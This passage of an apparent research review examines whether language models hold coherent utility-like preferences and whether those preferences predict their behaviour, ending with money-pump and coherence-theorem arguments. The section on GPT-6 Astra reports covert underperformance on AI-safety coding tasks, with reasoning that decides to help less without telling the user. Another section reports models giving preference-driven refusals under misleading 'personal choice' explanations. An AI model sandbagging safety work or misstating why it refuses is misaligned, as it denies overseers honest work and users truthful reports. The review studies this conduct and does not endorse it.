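Random noise can also make a curve fail. Ajayi and colleagues illustrate a passing curve with the percentages 10, 20, 35, 50, 65, 75 and 90. Suppose these are a model's true probabilities of choosing each version, so that every improvement makes the choice more likely. If the model answers 20 independent times per version, it will choose the first version twice on average and the second four times, but the first count will still exceed the second about 13% of the time. The binomial probabilities for all seven counts imply that the observed curve will rise or stay level at all six steps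 only about 40% of the time. A perfectly coherent but noisy model like this would therefore score well below the study's average.

Random variation between answers probably isn't the main explanation of the results, because the researchers set the temperature to 0. A model then gives its most probable answer each time, so its 20 answers should mostly be identical within each order. But this setting also exaggerates small effects. If a change of wording lowers a model's probability of choosing happiness over the alligator from 51% to 49%, the share of answers choosing happiness can drop from 100% to 0%. A dramatic reversal may therefore reflect a small shift in a near-tie. Ajayi and colleagues describe a resampling check for noise but report no results from it.

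A model can also score well by being insensitive. If it always saves the alligator, its curve is seven zeros, which passes. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score, but only 58% of its curves rose by a statistically significant margin, the smallest share of any model. GPT-5.4-Nano without reasoning passed only 25.3% of the time, but 86.1% of its curves rose significantly. Some of the difference between models' scores may therefore come from how many comparisons each model answered one-sidedly.

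GLM-4.5 Base, a model trained only to predict text, had the lowest score, passing 10.1% of the time. The researchers read its probabilities directly instead of counting answers, and exact ties between such probabilities almost never occur. A flat curve with tiny fluctuations would therefore nearly always fail, since seven numbers in random order are in increasing order in only one of 5,040 cases. This makes the score not comparable with the others, and it can't show how much later training contributes to coherence.

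Finally, the ladders may be imperfect. GPT-5.5 checked 146 candidate ladders, and the researchers kept 100, all of which passed tests of whether GPT-5.5 could recover the intended order. But when GPT-5.5 judged whether each step changed only the intended property, nine of the 146 passed outright and 115 were inconclusive. The researchers didn't exclude the inconclusive ones on this ground. If a step also changes something else, a model may have a reason to like the "better" version less.

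Despite these problems, the versions' positions on a ladder helped predict the models' choices. Ajayi and colleagues fitted a simple model to 80% of the comparisons and used it to rank the rest by how likely the language model was to pick the ladder option. It ranked a randomly chosen comparison where the language model picked that option above a randomly chosen one where it didn't 91.8% of the time, compared with 66.4% after they shuffled the positions. So the language models respond to improvements in roughly the right direction, and the reversals concern finer distinctions.

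### Two ways of asking for a price

Ford and colleagues tested whether models answer consistently across question formats, using a method that separates random noise from lasting disagreement. They gave six models a short description of a user, such as a traveller who cares most about a low fare, and asked two kinds of question on the user's behalf. The first named a flight, an apartment or a hotel room and asked for the most the user would pay. The second showed two offers with prices and asked how much the second price would have to change for the user to like both offers equally.

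To connect the answers, they assumed that the utility of an offer is the dollar value of the item minus its price:

U(item at price p) = U(item) − p.

Economists call this quasi-linearity. Each item gets its own value, with no assumption about how much an hour of travel or a square foot of space is worth. If a single set of values describes the user, the answers must pass two checks.

Suppose flight X costs $360 and flight Y costs $220. Asked about each flight alone, the model says the user would pay at most $400 for X and $300 for Y. At the listed prices, X leaves the user $40 better off and Y leaves her $80 better off, so Y could cost $40 more before she stopped preferring it. If the model is asked to compare the flights directly and says Y would have to be $10 cheaper to match X, the two formats disagree by $50 and lead to different recommendations, Y from the separate questions and X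 from the direct comparison.

The other check uses only direct comparisons. If, in the model's answers, flight M matches X when M costs $25 more, and Y matches M when Y costs $30 more, then Y should match X when Y costs $55 more. If the model's direct answer is $40, the gap is $15.

Ford and colleagues asked each question 15 times and compared the averages. They also searched for the values that came closest to reproducing all the answers about a given user and type of item. The remaining typical errors were:

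| Model | Flights | Apartments (monthly rent) | Hotels (per night) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $17 | $38 | $109 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $8 | $48 | $104 |
| GPT-5.5 | $15 | $52 | $106 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | $11 | $74 | $128 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | $18 | $142 | $198 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | $18 | $65 | $247 |

The errors were about 2–6% of the listed prices for flights and apartments, and 19–45% for hotels. Random noise can't explain most of these errors. When the researchers simulated answers that came from a single set of values but fluctuated as much as the real ones, the errors were usually much smaller. They could reject the hypothesis of a single set of values in all nine combinations of user and type of item for five of the models, and in four of the nine for Qwen.

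Changing the question format caused more inconsistency than adding up comparisons did. Answers in the two formats differed by a statistically significant amount in 42% of cases for Qwen and 88% for Llama, with the other models in between. But the preferred offer clearly differed between formats in at most six of 48 cases per model. So the order of the user's preferences mostly stayed the same, but their strength in dollars often changed. Buchanan and Foster found much the same when they added a third portfolio.

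Splitting a comparison into smaller steps made the models' answers less consistent. For four gradual changes, such as a shorter flight, Ford and colleagues compared the sum of the step-by-step answers with the direct answer. Depending on the model, the average gap was 0.5–8% of the price with two steps and 10–36% with 16. Small errors in the same direction may accumulate, although four examples are too few to establish a general pattern.

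The test depends on quasi-linearity, an assumption that some sensible users violate. Someone with only $300 to spend on a hotel would pay at most $300 for either a good room or an excellent one, so her answers about single rooms imply no difference in value. But if both rooms cost $200, she might accept an increase of up to $100 for the excellent one. Her answers would fail the test even though a utility function over rooms and leftover money could describe them. Failing the test therefore rules out only a quasi-linear utility function. Budget effects should matter little for flights that cost a few hundred dollars, but hotel prices went up to $1,000 a night, which makes the large hotel errors harder to interpret.

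The failures resemble those of Lichtenstein and Slovic's students, who chose one bet but put a higher price on the other. But Ford and colleagues didn't ask people the same questions, so we don't know whether models are less consistent than the users they represent. The questions were also about a user's preferences, and a model with coherent values of its own might still represent someone else's badly.

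### Inferring the price from choices

A researcher can also work out what a model is willing to pay from its choices, without asking it for amounts. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) had models choose between 240 pairs of rooms at a Hong Kong hotel on behalf of a user. The rooms differed in view, floor, price and four other features. The researchers fitted a utility function in which each feature adds a fixed amount, then divided each feature's weight by the weight of price to estimate what the model would pay for it.

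We can calculate from their estimates that access to the hotel's club was worth roughly HK$1,900 a night to Llama 3.3 70B, HK$1,350 to GPT-4o and HK$700 to Gemini-3-Pro. The whole room cost between HK$1,600 and HK$3,200. By the same calculation, listing a room second counted against it for Llama about as much as adding HK$960 to its price. For the other two models, the order mattered less than a HK$40 difference in price.

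Several smaller models did much worse. They tended to choose the first room whatever it offered, and the functions fitted to their choices sometimes implied that the models preferred to pay more. The functions fit the three larger models' choices well, but Reusens and colleagues didn't test them on held-out choices, so this result meets only the weakest standard.

Other changes to the prompt gave the models a reason to answer differently. The researchers told them that the user was on a business trip with all expenses paid or was a student travelling on a tight budget, and in other versions included the user's past choices. Models generally valued the features more highly than real hotel guests do, especially for the business traveller. Examples of a user choosing cheaper rooms brought their valuations closer to those of real guests. A model that makes decisions for different people should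 not have one fixed price for a view, so not every change between users is incoherence. We can still ask whether its valuations are consistent for the same user.

### Sharing money and trading currency

It is less clear whether a change of context gives a reason to choose differently in *What Do LLMs Want?*, a Federal Reserve staff working paper by Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026). In the paper, open-weight models played the dictator game, in which player A offers player B a share p of a pot of money. If B accepts, A keeps the rest. If B refuses, A keeps everything. A player who cares only about money should therefore offer nothing, but most of the models offered close to half.

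The researchers described these offers with a utility function that penalises inequality:

v(p) = (1 − p) − α·max(1 − 2p, 0) − β·max(2p − 1, 0).

Here α measures A's dislike of having more than B, and β measures A's dislike of having less. Keeping everything is worth 1 − α and splitting the pot evenly is worth ½, so A prefers the even split when α is greater than ½. The fitted value of α was about 0.17 for Llama 4 Maverick and about 1.5 or higher for every other model with an estimate, compared with about 0.4 in a review of experiments with people. Gemma 3 always offered nothing, so the researchers couldn't estimate its parameters. The size of the pot made almost no difference to any model, as we would expect if the models cared about shares.

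The description of the game mattered much more. When asked to advise player A, Mistral Small 3.2 suggested offering about 6% of the pot. It offered about 29% when the prompt addressed it directly as a player, and about 51% when the prompt described the two players in the third person and then assigned it the role of A. An adviser may have a duty to put the client first, so the low offer could be reasonable. The gap between 29% and 51% is harder to justify, since the model makes the same decision as a player in both versions.

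Cook and colleagues then disguised the game as a currency trade. A trader with a position worth $100,000 can offer it to an institutional buyer at a discount p. If the buyer accepts, the trader receives (1 − p) × $100,000, and otherwise the trader receives the full amount. The trader's payoffs have the same structure as player A's, but both Llama 4 models' offers fell to zero in the currency versions. Other models' offers also generally fell as the setting became more anonymous and abstract.

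No function of the two payoffs alone can predict both the even splits and the zero discounts. But a single utility function can fit both decisions if the outcome includes the relationship between the parties. That distinction is reasonable, because few people would expect even a currency trader who shares windfalls with strangers to give half of a position to a bank. The change in behaviour may therefore be justified.

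The models' explanations suggest that they also drew on memory. According to Cook and colleagues, the disguise seemed to work partly because it kept models from recalling published research on such games. One response from Phi 4 defended an offer of 40% by saying that people commonly accept such offers. This would be a good reason in the ultimatum game, where a refusal leaves both players with nothing, but in the dictator game player A loses nothing if the offer is refused. If the model confused the two games, the fitted α measures its recall as well as any concern for fairness.

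The researchers also gave language models a job-search task, in which an unemployed worker receives a new wage offer each day and every job is permanent. Nearly all the models sometimes accepted a wage below the unemployment benefit. No degree of impatience could justify this, because the worker would receive more by refusing every such offer. Cook and colleagues treat these answers as errors and add random mistakes to their model of the agent.

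### News articles, essays and vlogs

People rarely ask a deployed model directly which of two outcomes it prefers, but they do ask it to write things, and writing involves choices. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) placed the same pairs of options in five contexts: a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post, a video blog script, and a neutral version with no task. Five models reasoned briefly in each context and then chose between the options.

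In one experiment, Trhlik and colleagues had the models compare 15 countries on six traits, and repeated each question 20 times to distinguish the effect of context from noise. For each model and trait, they tested whether the choices differed between two contexts. The difference was statistically significant in 37% of 300 tests, when chance alone would produce about 5%. Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest model, changed least, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed most.

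Some of this variation may be justified. A model might reasonably pick one country as having the more interesting culture for Reddit readers and another for newspaper readers. But a country's life expectancy and how democratic it is don't depend on whether someone is writing a news article or a video script, and 31% of the tests on these two traits also found a difference.

In another experiment, they fitted utilities to choices among 50 outcomes. The broad order of the categories stayed the same across contexts, but the order within a category often changed. Changing the context shifted exchange rates between outcomes by a median factor of 2.47. For example, if one context implied that a model valued ten lives in one region as much as one life in another, a typical change of context would turn the ten into about 25 or four. Paraphrasing the question or changing the temperature had far smaller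 effects, so the checks Mazeika and colleagues ran with different phrasings and languages would not have revealed these shifts.

In the country experiment, all five models leaned further towards richer countries in the neutral context than they did on average across contexts, and further towards poorer countries in the video script. The neutral context was therefore not a midpoint between the others. A survey without a task measures how a model answers surveys, which is only one of many contexts.

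### Strong and weak preferences

Daniel Paleka's *The two types of LLM preferences* (2024) distinguishes a language model's strong preferences, which "persist across reasonable variations in context, wording, and framing", from its weak ones. Weak preferences are statistical tendencies that appear when we average over many trials but flip when the conditions change. The preference for more happiness over less, for instance, looks strong, as does the broad order of categories in Trhlik and colleagues' experiment. Most exchange rates look weak, as do many choices between an improved outcome and an unrelated one.

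The word "reasonable" matters here. A preference for the cheaper room can be strong even if it disappears when an employer pays, because who pays is relevant to what the user wants, but not if it disappears when someone swaps the order of the rooms.

We can't tell from an average whether a preference is strong or weak. Suppose one model always picks x under three wordings and never picks it under two others, while another picks x 60% of the time under every wording. Both choose x in 60% of all trials, so a random utility model fitted to the pooled answers gives both the same utilities. But someone who knows the wording can predict the first model perfectly and the second correctly only 60% of the time. The first model has a framing effect and the second is noisy. A survey has to report results for each wording separately to show the difference.

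Some apparent preferences are even weaker. When Mahajan and colleagues allowed neutral answers in their abstract comparisons of values, models chose them 48% to 100% of the time. The researchers also wrote each model's own ranking of 16 values into its instructions before it decided the dilemmas. This rarely brought a model's decisions closer to its ranking, and it moved the Claude models' decisions further away.

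Lydia Nottingham, who worked on that study, uses Paleka's distinction to argue against using utility functions at all. Her essay *Model AI decision-making through Markov chains, not utility functions* describes a model as having, in each state, certain probabilities of producing each response, which may conflict with its probabilities in another state. Her objection about conflicting states is serious, but her point that models answer randomly is less so, because a random utility model allows for that. Her alternative also has a drawback, because a description that lists separate probabilities for every state can fit any behaviour, just as a utility function over whole histories can, and it makes no prediction about a state that isn't on the list.

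A forecaster could fit a different utility function for each of Trhlik and colleagues' five contexts, as a middle option between one function for everything and a separate entry for every prompt. These five functions would describe the model better than a single function does, but to predict its choices in a sixth context, the forecaster would also need to know how the utilities change from one context to another.

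## Do measured preferences predict what models do?

So far, measured preferences have predicted language models' advice far better than the quality of their work. Suppose a survey finds that a model ranks saving a panda above saving a cockroach. The ranking would matter more if the model also advised people to donate to pandas, or worked harder when it believed that a panda's life depended on its work. Giving advice resembles answering a survey, since the model compares options in words in both cases, whereas nobody asks the model to compare anything when it works on a task.

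### Advice and open-ended choices

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied five unnamed leading models. Each model compared 72 donation recipients in all 2,556 pairs. It also ranked 36 of them in a single list, which closely matched its pairwise choices (correlations of 0.91 to 0.92). In separate conversations, the researchers asked each model to advise a user who wanted to donate. When the model had to recommend one of two recipients, its advice closely followed its preferences (correlations of 0.94 to 0.98). When it had to divide $100,000 among 36 recipients, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91.

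The first of these results is less impressive than it looks because "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I donate to?" are nearly the same question. The prompt also described the decision as subjective, which may have encouraged the models to apply their own tastes. Dividing a sum of money is a better test because it changes the form of the answer. Lichtenstein and Slovic's students often reversed their rankings after that kind of change, but the models mostly kept theirs.

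The models' preferences also affected whether they gave advice at all. Because they often refused, the researchers repeated each question up to 100 times and counted the attempts. All five models refused more often when they liked the recipients less (correlations of 0.57 to 0.83). Three models also explained their refusals differently, describing the choice as a personal one in 96–99% of refusals concerning the best-liked quarter of recipients, compared with 51–61% for the least-liked quarter. A user who received one of these refusals could not tell that the model's preferences had affected it.

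Mazeika and colleagues asked models questions with no listed options, such as which painting they would save from a fire at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum, and checked whether each model's answer was the one with the highest fitted utility. The largest models gave that answer more than 60% of the time, and the share rose steeply with general capability. If a model can choose among more than a few paintings, this is much better than guessing. But the fire is hypothetical, like the choices in the survey, and a model that simply favours the most famous painting would give matching answers in both.

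In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), 20 models had to carry out the tasks they chose. They chose shorter tasks for dull work, such as alphabetizing, than for creative work. They also preferred explaining concepts to giving relationship advice, and avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. More capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences. This design addresses the complaint that survey choices have no consequences, although the only consequence here was what the model had to write next.

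Preferences can even affect choices that are meant to be random. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) had models rate leisure activities and then, in a separate conversation, pick one of two at random for some friends visiting Los Angeles. The correlation between an activity's rating and how often the model picked it was 0.82 for GPT-5.5 on its highest reasoning setting and 0.46 for Claude Opus 4.8. When the models had a coin-flipping tool, the correlations nearly vanished. A tool that gave only the current time helped less, because the model still had to decide how to turn the time into a choice. With that tool, GPT-5.5's correlation was still 0.53.

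The models may have been trying to choose what the friends would enjoy, so Betley and colleagues also asked how good each activity would be for the user. In most of the biased cases, the models' own preferences still predicted their picks after controlling for these ratings. For Claude Opus 4.8, the ratings of the user's welfare predicted its picks better than its own preferences did.

These studies mostly test whether a model's measured ranking of outcomes predicts its behavior. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) also tests whether the weight it gives each outcome does. It fits a model's preferences to its answers to direct questions and uses them to predict its choices in the final round of several games, when it has no later rounds to plan for. The predictions covered the model's own payoff, its partner's payoff, inequality and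 an environmental outcome, and were most consistently wrong about the model's own payoff. The errors about partners' payoffs and the environment varied with the game and the model.

Such mismatches may come from mistaken beliefs, as Romeo's choice did, rather than from values. To separate the two, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, ask a language model for its probabilities as well as its decision. They then look for the costs that best explain the decision given those probabilities.

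### Working harder for a preferred outcome

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Yujun Zhou and Christopher Ackerman tested whether models do better work when the work would bring about an outcome they prefer. They first fitted utilities to the forced choices of seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. The outcomes were political policies and numbers of lives saved, grouped by religion, country or species. The utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average.

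Each model then wrote essays, abstracts for grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and translated passages from Chinese. The prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's piece won. The model did each task twice, once with an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and once with an outcome from the bottom third. Three other language models then compared the two pieces without seeing the outcomes. Zhou and Ackerman ran three further comparisons to check that the judges could detect a difference in quality:

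| Comparison | Wins for the first version | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome or low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Strong appeal for effort or no appeal | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome or no outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The appeal for effort significantly improved the writing in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, while high-ranked outcomes didn't significantly improve it in any. The appeal made the failure reports 66 words longer on average, but a high-ranked outcome added fewer than two words. Letting the models reason before they wrote their essays didn't help either.

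The percentages leave out ties, and more than half of the 8,400 comparisons between high- and low-ranked outcomes were ties. If we count each tie as half a win, the top of the interval falls from 53.6% to about 51.7%. So any average effect is probably very small.

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that the preferences found in the survey don't motivate the models. An appeal for effort improved the models' writing, so they had room to do better, but the prospect of saving 1,000 lives didn't lead them to do so. This answers the objection that the models would show no effect, whatever they valued, because developers train them to do their best on every request.

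A weaker version of the objection remains plausible. Training may teach a model to produce what the user asks for, which is often less than its best work. Unlike a sponsor's promise, an appeal for effort changes the request. Such a model might have real preferences about outcomes but not act on them when following instructions.

The choice of prizes also matters. An expected utility maximiser with no preference for saving effort should try as hard as it can for any prize it prefers to nothing, whether that is saving one life or 1,000. In three of the four groups of outcomes, even the lowest-ranked ones were rescues, so the theory predicts equally good work for the high and low versions. It predicts worse work only when the model would rather nobody received the prize.

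Some results fit this account. Harmful prizes lowered the quality of the writing. In the tenth of comparisons with the largest gaps in utility, the high-ranked side won 57.3% of the time. The excess over 50% came entirely from the policies, and it seems to reflect poor work for policies with low measured utility. But a maximiser with no aversion to effort would already do its best for any good prize, so an appeal for effort shouldn't improve its writing. The models therefore don't fit this account either, unless the appeal also gave them information about what the judges wanted.

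The incentives were also hypothetical, and the models had little reason to believe the sponsor was real. They can't have ignored the prizes completely, because the harmful ones changed their writing. But a mention of something harmful may trigger the caution that models learn in training even if they don't believe the story, so this result doesn't show that they took the good prizes seriously.

In a similar test, Slama and colleagues told five models that correctly answering yes-or-no questions about a passage would help the user win money for a particular recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate for recipients they preferred, one was slightly less accurate, and two showed no clear relationship between preference and accuracy. In the model with the strongest relationship, accuracy rose only from 88.9% for the least-preferred recipients to 89.5% for the most-preferred.

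They also gave the models longer tasks, research questions and hacking challenges, on behalf of each model's five favourite and five least favourite recipients. They found no significant differences between the two groups, but could have detected only large ones. Each model attempted the research questions 1,325 times for each group. If it succeeded about half the time, chance alone would often produce a gap of two percentage points, which would hide an effect as small as the one on yes-or-no questions.

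By contrast, an exploratory experiment by Betley and colleagues suggests that measured preferences do predict behavior. They asked models to send 0.01 bitcoin to a named recipient using a tool that always returned an error, and counted how many times each model tried before it gave up. The models tended to make more attempts for recipients they had separately rated more highly, with correlations of 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. There were only about 15 recipients, so the lowest correlation could be due to chance. Models may also give up sooner on controversial recipients out of caution, even though the researchers excluded outright refusals.

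If the effect is real, it may be because nobody had told the models when to stop. A request for an essay makes it fairly clear when the work is finished, but a model whose payment keeps failing has to decide how long to keep trying. Requests for advice about donations also leave the model to decide what to recommend. Slama and colleagues suggest that training for helpfulness may suppress a model's preferences while it works on a user's task. If so, those preferences would mainly affect what the model does where the task leaves something open.

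### Consistent and random errors

In a long task, a model makes many decisions one after another, and small variations can lead to very different results. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether models fail in the same way each time, as an agent with the wrong goal might, or fail unpredictably. They divide a model's error on a task into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

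Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the correct one. Variance measures how widely individual runs scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the total error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake on every run, and 1 if its average result is correct and all of its error is random.

For example, Hägele and colleagues had models fix software bugs and recorded a 1 for each automated test the new code passed and a 0 for each one it failed. Suppose a model passes a test in 20% of its runs. Its average result is 0.2 and the correct result is 1, so the squared bias is 0.8² = 0.64. The variance is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The total error is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.8, and error-incoherence is 0.16/0.8 = 0.2.

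They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, all of which newer models have since surpassed. The tasks included exam questions, software bugs and questions about AI safety, and the models usually attempted each one at least 30 times. In every setting, error-incoherence was higher on tasks where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder tasks take longer, so the researchers also compared runs on the same task. The longer half of the runs had considerably higher error-incoherence than the shorter half, although the two halves were about equally successful.

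This doesn't show that long reasoning causes inconsistency, because a model may reason for longer when it is confused. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Long reasoning therefore seems more likely to result from uncertainty than to cause it. Averaging several answers also reduced error-incoherence, because it reduces variance without changing bias. But an agent can't average several attempts at an action that takes effect immediately, such as sending an email or deleting a file.

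As the Qwen3 models grew, their error-incoherence fell on easy questions, but on the hardest ones it stayed level or rose, with a lot of noise. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models of various sizes to imitate, step by step, an algorithm that finds the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger models reduced their bias faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps. The researchers expect the failures of advanced AI systems to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

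Their measure supports this forecast less strongly than its name suggests. In the software example, error-incoherence equals the pass rate, so a model that improves from passing the test 20% of the time to 60% becomes three times as incoherent by this measure, even though it reaches the goal more often. On the hardest questions, some of the increase in incoherence with model size may therefore occur because larger models occasionally succeed where smaller ones consistently fail. This problem affects the comparison between long and short runs less, because their success rates were similar.

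A large bias need not come from a wrong goal either, because a model that has learned a false fact will give the same wrong answer every time. A model with a wrong goal can also vary its answers. For example, a model whose goal is to fail a four-option question might pick at random among the three wrong options to look less suspicious. If we measure squared error across the four options, its squared bias is 4/3 and its variance is 2/3, so a third of its error counts as incoherence even though it achieves its goal every time.

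The tasks also had clear correct answers, and Hägele and colleagues saw no meaningful flaw in what training had rewarded on these tasks. They acknowledge that if training rewards the wrong thing, bias could dominate as models become more capable. Their forecast of accidents therefore depends partly on developers rewarding the right behaviour.

Tom Everitt and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to distinguish a model that can't reach a goal from one that doesn't fully use its abilities. They measured how well models performed the parts of a task, such as estimating the heights of blocks, and used the results to predict how well the models would do on the whole task if they fully used those abilities. Most models fell short of the prediction. The shortfall was fairly consistent across tasks, and encouragement in the prompt made only a moderate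 difference. The prompt assigned the goals, so the results don't show what else the models may value.

### One coding task under two descriptions

In November 2026, OpenAI published *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, a study of its GPT-6 Astra model. The study used pairs of coding tasks with the same technical content but different names, comments and documentation, so that one version looked like research on making AI safe and the other like research on making it more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme in the safety version and about 16% in the capabilities version, according to the passages Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*.

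A Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, gives more of the results. The earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on both versions. Astra's gap was six percentage points, and it narrowed as the researchers excluded more runs:

- Without the runs in which Astra openly refused, the gap was 5 points.
- Without those in which its private reasoning stated an intention to hold back either, it was 4.7 points.
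- Without any run whose reasoning contained even a brief ethical doubt, it was 0.75 points.

OpenAI also examined its staff's everyday coding work with Astra. In 0.25% of safety tasks and 0.11% of capabilities tasks, the model's reasoning showed an explicit decision to help less without telling the user. Ethical doubts appeared in 7.9% of reasoning records for safety work and 2.9% of those for capabilities work.

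A utility function that ranks only the finished code can't explain the gap, because the same code was worth more effort under one description than under the other. But a function can fit if the outcomes it ranks also include what the code is for. Broome's test allows this, since it can be reasonable to care about the purpose of one's work.

The gap also seems to reflect a learned and fairly consistent tendency rather than random error. Individual runs may have varied a great deal, but the averages under the two descriptions differed, which is a difference in bias. An instruction to be careful widened the gap by 50%, as we would expect if Astra was worried about doing harm. During reinforcement learning, the gap grew from almost nothing to six points.

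It is harder to say what the tendency is. A model that cared about safety and understood the tasks would presumably put more effort into safety research, not less. But safety research often involves things that look harmful, such as training a model to evade its monitors. Marcus Williams of OpenAI says there is no evidence that Astra's underperformance was strategic. His simpler explanation is that Astra finds the tasks "sketchy" but doesn't want to refuse openly. The models Zhou and Ackerman tested similarly did worse work for harmful prizes but no better work for good ones.

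The shrinking gap supports Williams's explanation but doesn't prove it. Discarding every run with a doubt probably removed more runs from the safety side, and those runs may have been on the tasks that were hardest or looked most harmful. The remaining runs may therefore be less well matched than the original pairs.

Astra may have been responding to the purpose of the work or only to alarming words. The published comparison can't distinguish these explanations because the wording was Astra's only clue to the purpose. Researchers could separate them by describing a harmless purpose in alarming words and a harmful one in bland words. If Astra's effort depended on the purpose, a utility function that includes purposes could predict its behaviour in new tasks. If its effort depended on the words, the gap would be a framing effect like those in the surveys.

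A survey of Astra's preferences might not have helped predict the gap. If Astra ranked safer AI above more capable AI, the fitted utilities would suggest that it would put more effort into the safety version, but it put in less.

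## Do capable agents have to maximise expected utility to avoid losses?

Forecasters could ignore much of the inconsistency in current models' choices if more capable systems were bound to lose it. A well-known argument for thinking they are is that an agent whose choices don't fit a utility function will sometimes needlessly give up things it wants, and a capable enough agent won't do this. The argument is fairly strong against preferences that run in a cycle. It is much weaker against preferential gaps, which also keep an agent from maximising expected utility.

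### The argument in three steps

Omohundro (2007), in *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, argued that self-modifying AI systems will converge on the design that economists use to describe rational agents. In a talk published as *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007), he based this argument on what he called vulnerabilities, which are things that waste a system's resources by the system's own standards. He claimed that an agent with no vulnerabilities must maximise expected utility.

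Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, makes a similar case in terms of dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy would give the agent more of something it cares about and no less of anything else. The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, summarises the argument before rejecting it:

1. Unless an agent can be represented as maximising expected utility, it is liable to follow dominated strategies.
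2. Sufficiently advanced AI agents will not follow dominated strategies.
3. So we will be able to represent sufficiently advanced AI agents as maximising expected utility.

Omohundro supports the claim about advanced agents with the story of a bird that mistook its reflection in a car's bumper for a rival, flew into it for hours, and came back every day for a month. Evolution removes such weaknesses only in situations that a species meets, but Omohundro expects a self-improving system to look for its weaknesses in advance and remove them. Even if he is right, the conclusion follows only if avoiding dominated strategies requires maximising expected utility.

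### Paying to go in circles

Yudkowsky's first example is a diner who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. She is about to get a slice of mushroom when a trader offers her pineapple instead for a penny, and she pays. She then accepts two free swaps, from pineapple to onion and from onion to mushroom. She is back to mushroom and has one penny less. If she would pay a penny for each swap, the trader can charge her for all three and then start again.

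This works only if the diner doesn't anticipate the later offers. Suppose she knows all three offers in advance and reasons backwards from the last one, a method called backward induction. She can tell that if she accepts the onion slice, she will then swap it for mushroom. She prefers pineapple to mushroom, so she keeps the pineapple slice. She has paid one penny for a slice she prefers to the original, so she ends up better off.

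Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, describes a pump that works on agents who plan ahead. In terms of pizza, the diner has the mushroom slice and knows that the trader will make up to three offers:

- She can pay a penny to keep the mushroom slice and end the dealing.
- If she refuses, she can swap mushroom for onion and end the dealing.
- If she refuses again, she can swap mushroom for pineapple.

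She would accept the pineapple if the trader offered it. Refusing the onion would therefore leave her with pineapple, so she would take the onion. That means she will end up with onion if she refuses to pay the penny. She prefers mushroom, even at the cost of a penny, so she pays. But she could have kept the mushroom slice for free by refusing every offer. Gustafsson shows that, with a longer series of offers, an agent whose preferences survive small changes in price would pay over a million dollars in the same way.

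The diner can avoid the loss by resolving to refuse every offer and sticking to it. But then she must turn down pineapple at the end, although she prefers it to the slice in her hand and nothing else is at stake. Gustafsson thinks it is irrational to choose against one's own preference like this.

### What the theorems prove

A money pump against cyclic preferences is far from a proof that agents must maximise expected utility. Yudkowsky says in a note that his examples are intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist, and refers readers to the mathematical literature for the real theorems. Thornley objects that the literature contains no theorem that proves the claim the argument relies on.

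The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem does not cover what happens to an agent that violates its axioms. Nor do Savage's theorem and a related result by Ethan Bolker and Richard Jeffrey.

Other results do involve losses, but they concern beliefs. Suppose someone thinks that a coin has a 60% chance of landing heads and a 70% chance of landing tails. She will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it lands heads and 70 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it lands tails. She then spends $1.30 to get back $1. This set of bets is called a Dutch book, and it gives her a reason to make her probabilities add up to 1, but not a reason to rank outcomes in any particular way or to be able to rank them all. Cox's theorem, which Yudkowsky also mentions, likewise concerns only beliefs. It shows that degrees of belief behave like probabilities if they meet certain conditions.

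The closest match is Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, which Yudkowsky names as the real argument for expected utility. It says that a policy for acting on observations is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some set of probabilities that gives every possible circumstance a positive chance. For example, suppose that three policies have these utilities:

| Policy | If it rains | If it stays dry |
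|---|---|---|
| P | 4 | 1 |
| Q | 1 | 4 |
| R | 2 | 2 |

Tossing a coin between P and Q gives an average of 2.5 whether or not it rains, so R is dominated, even though it looks like a sensible compromise. R also fails to maximise expected utility, whatever the probability of rain. If that probability is p, P has an expected utility of 1 + 3p and Q has 4 − 3p. These always average 2.5, so at least one of them is higher than R's 2.

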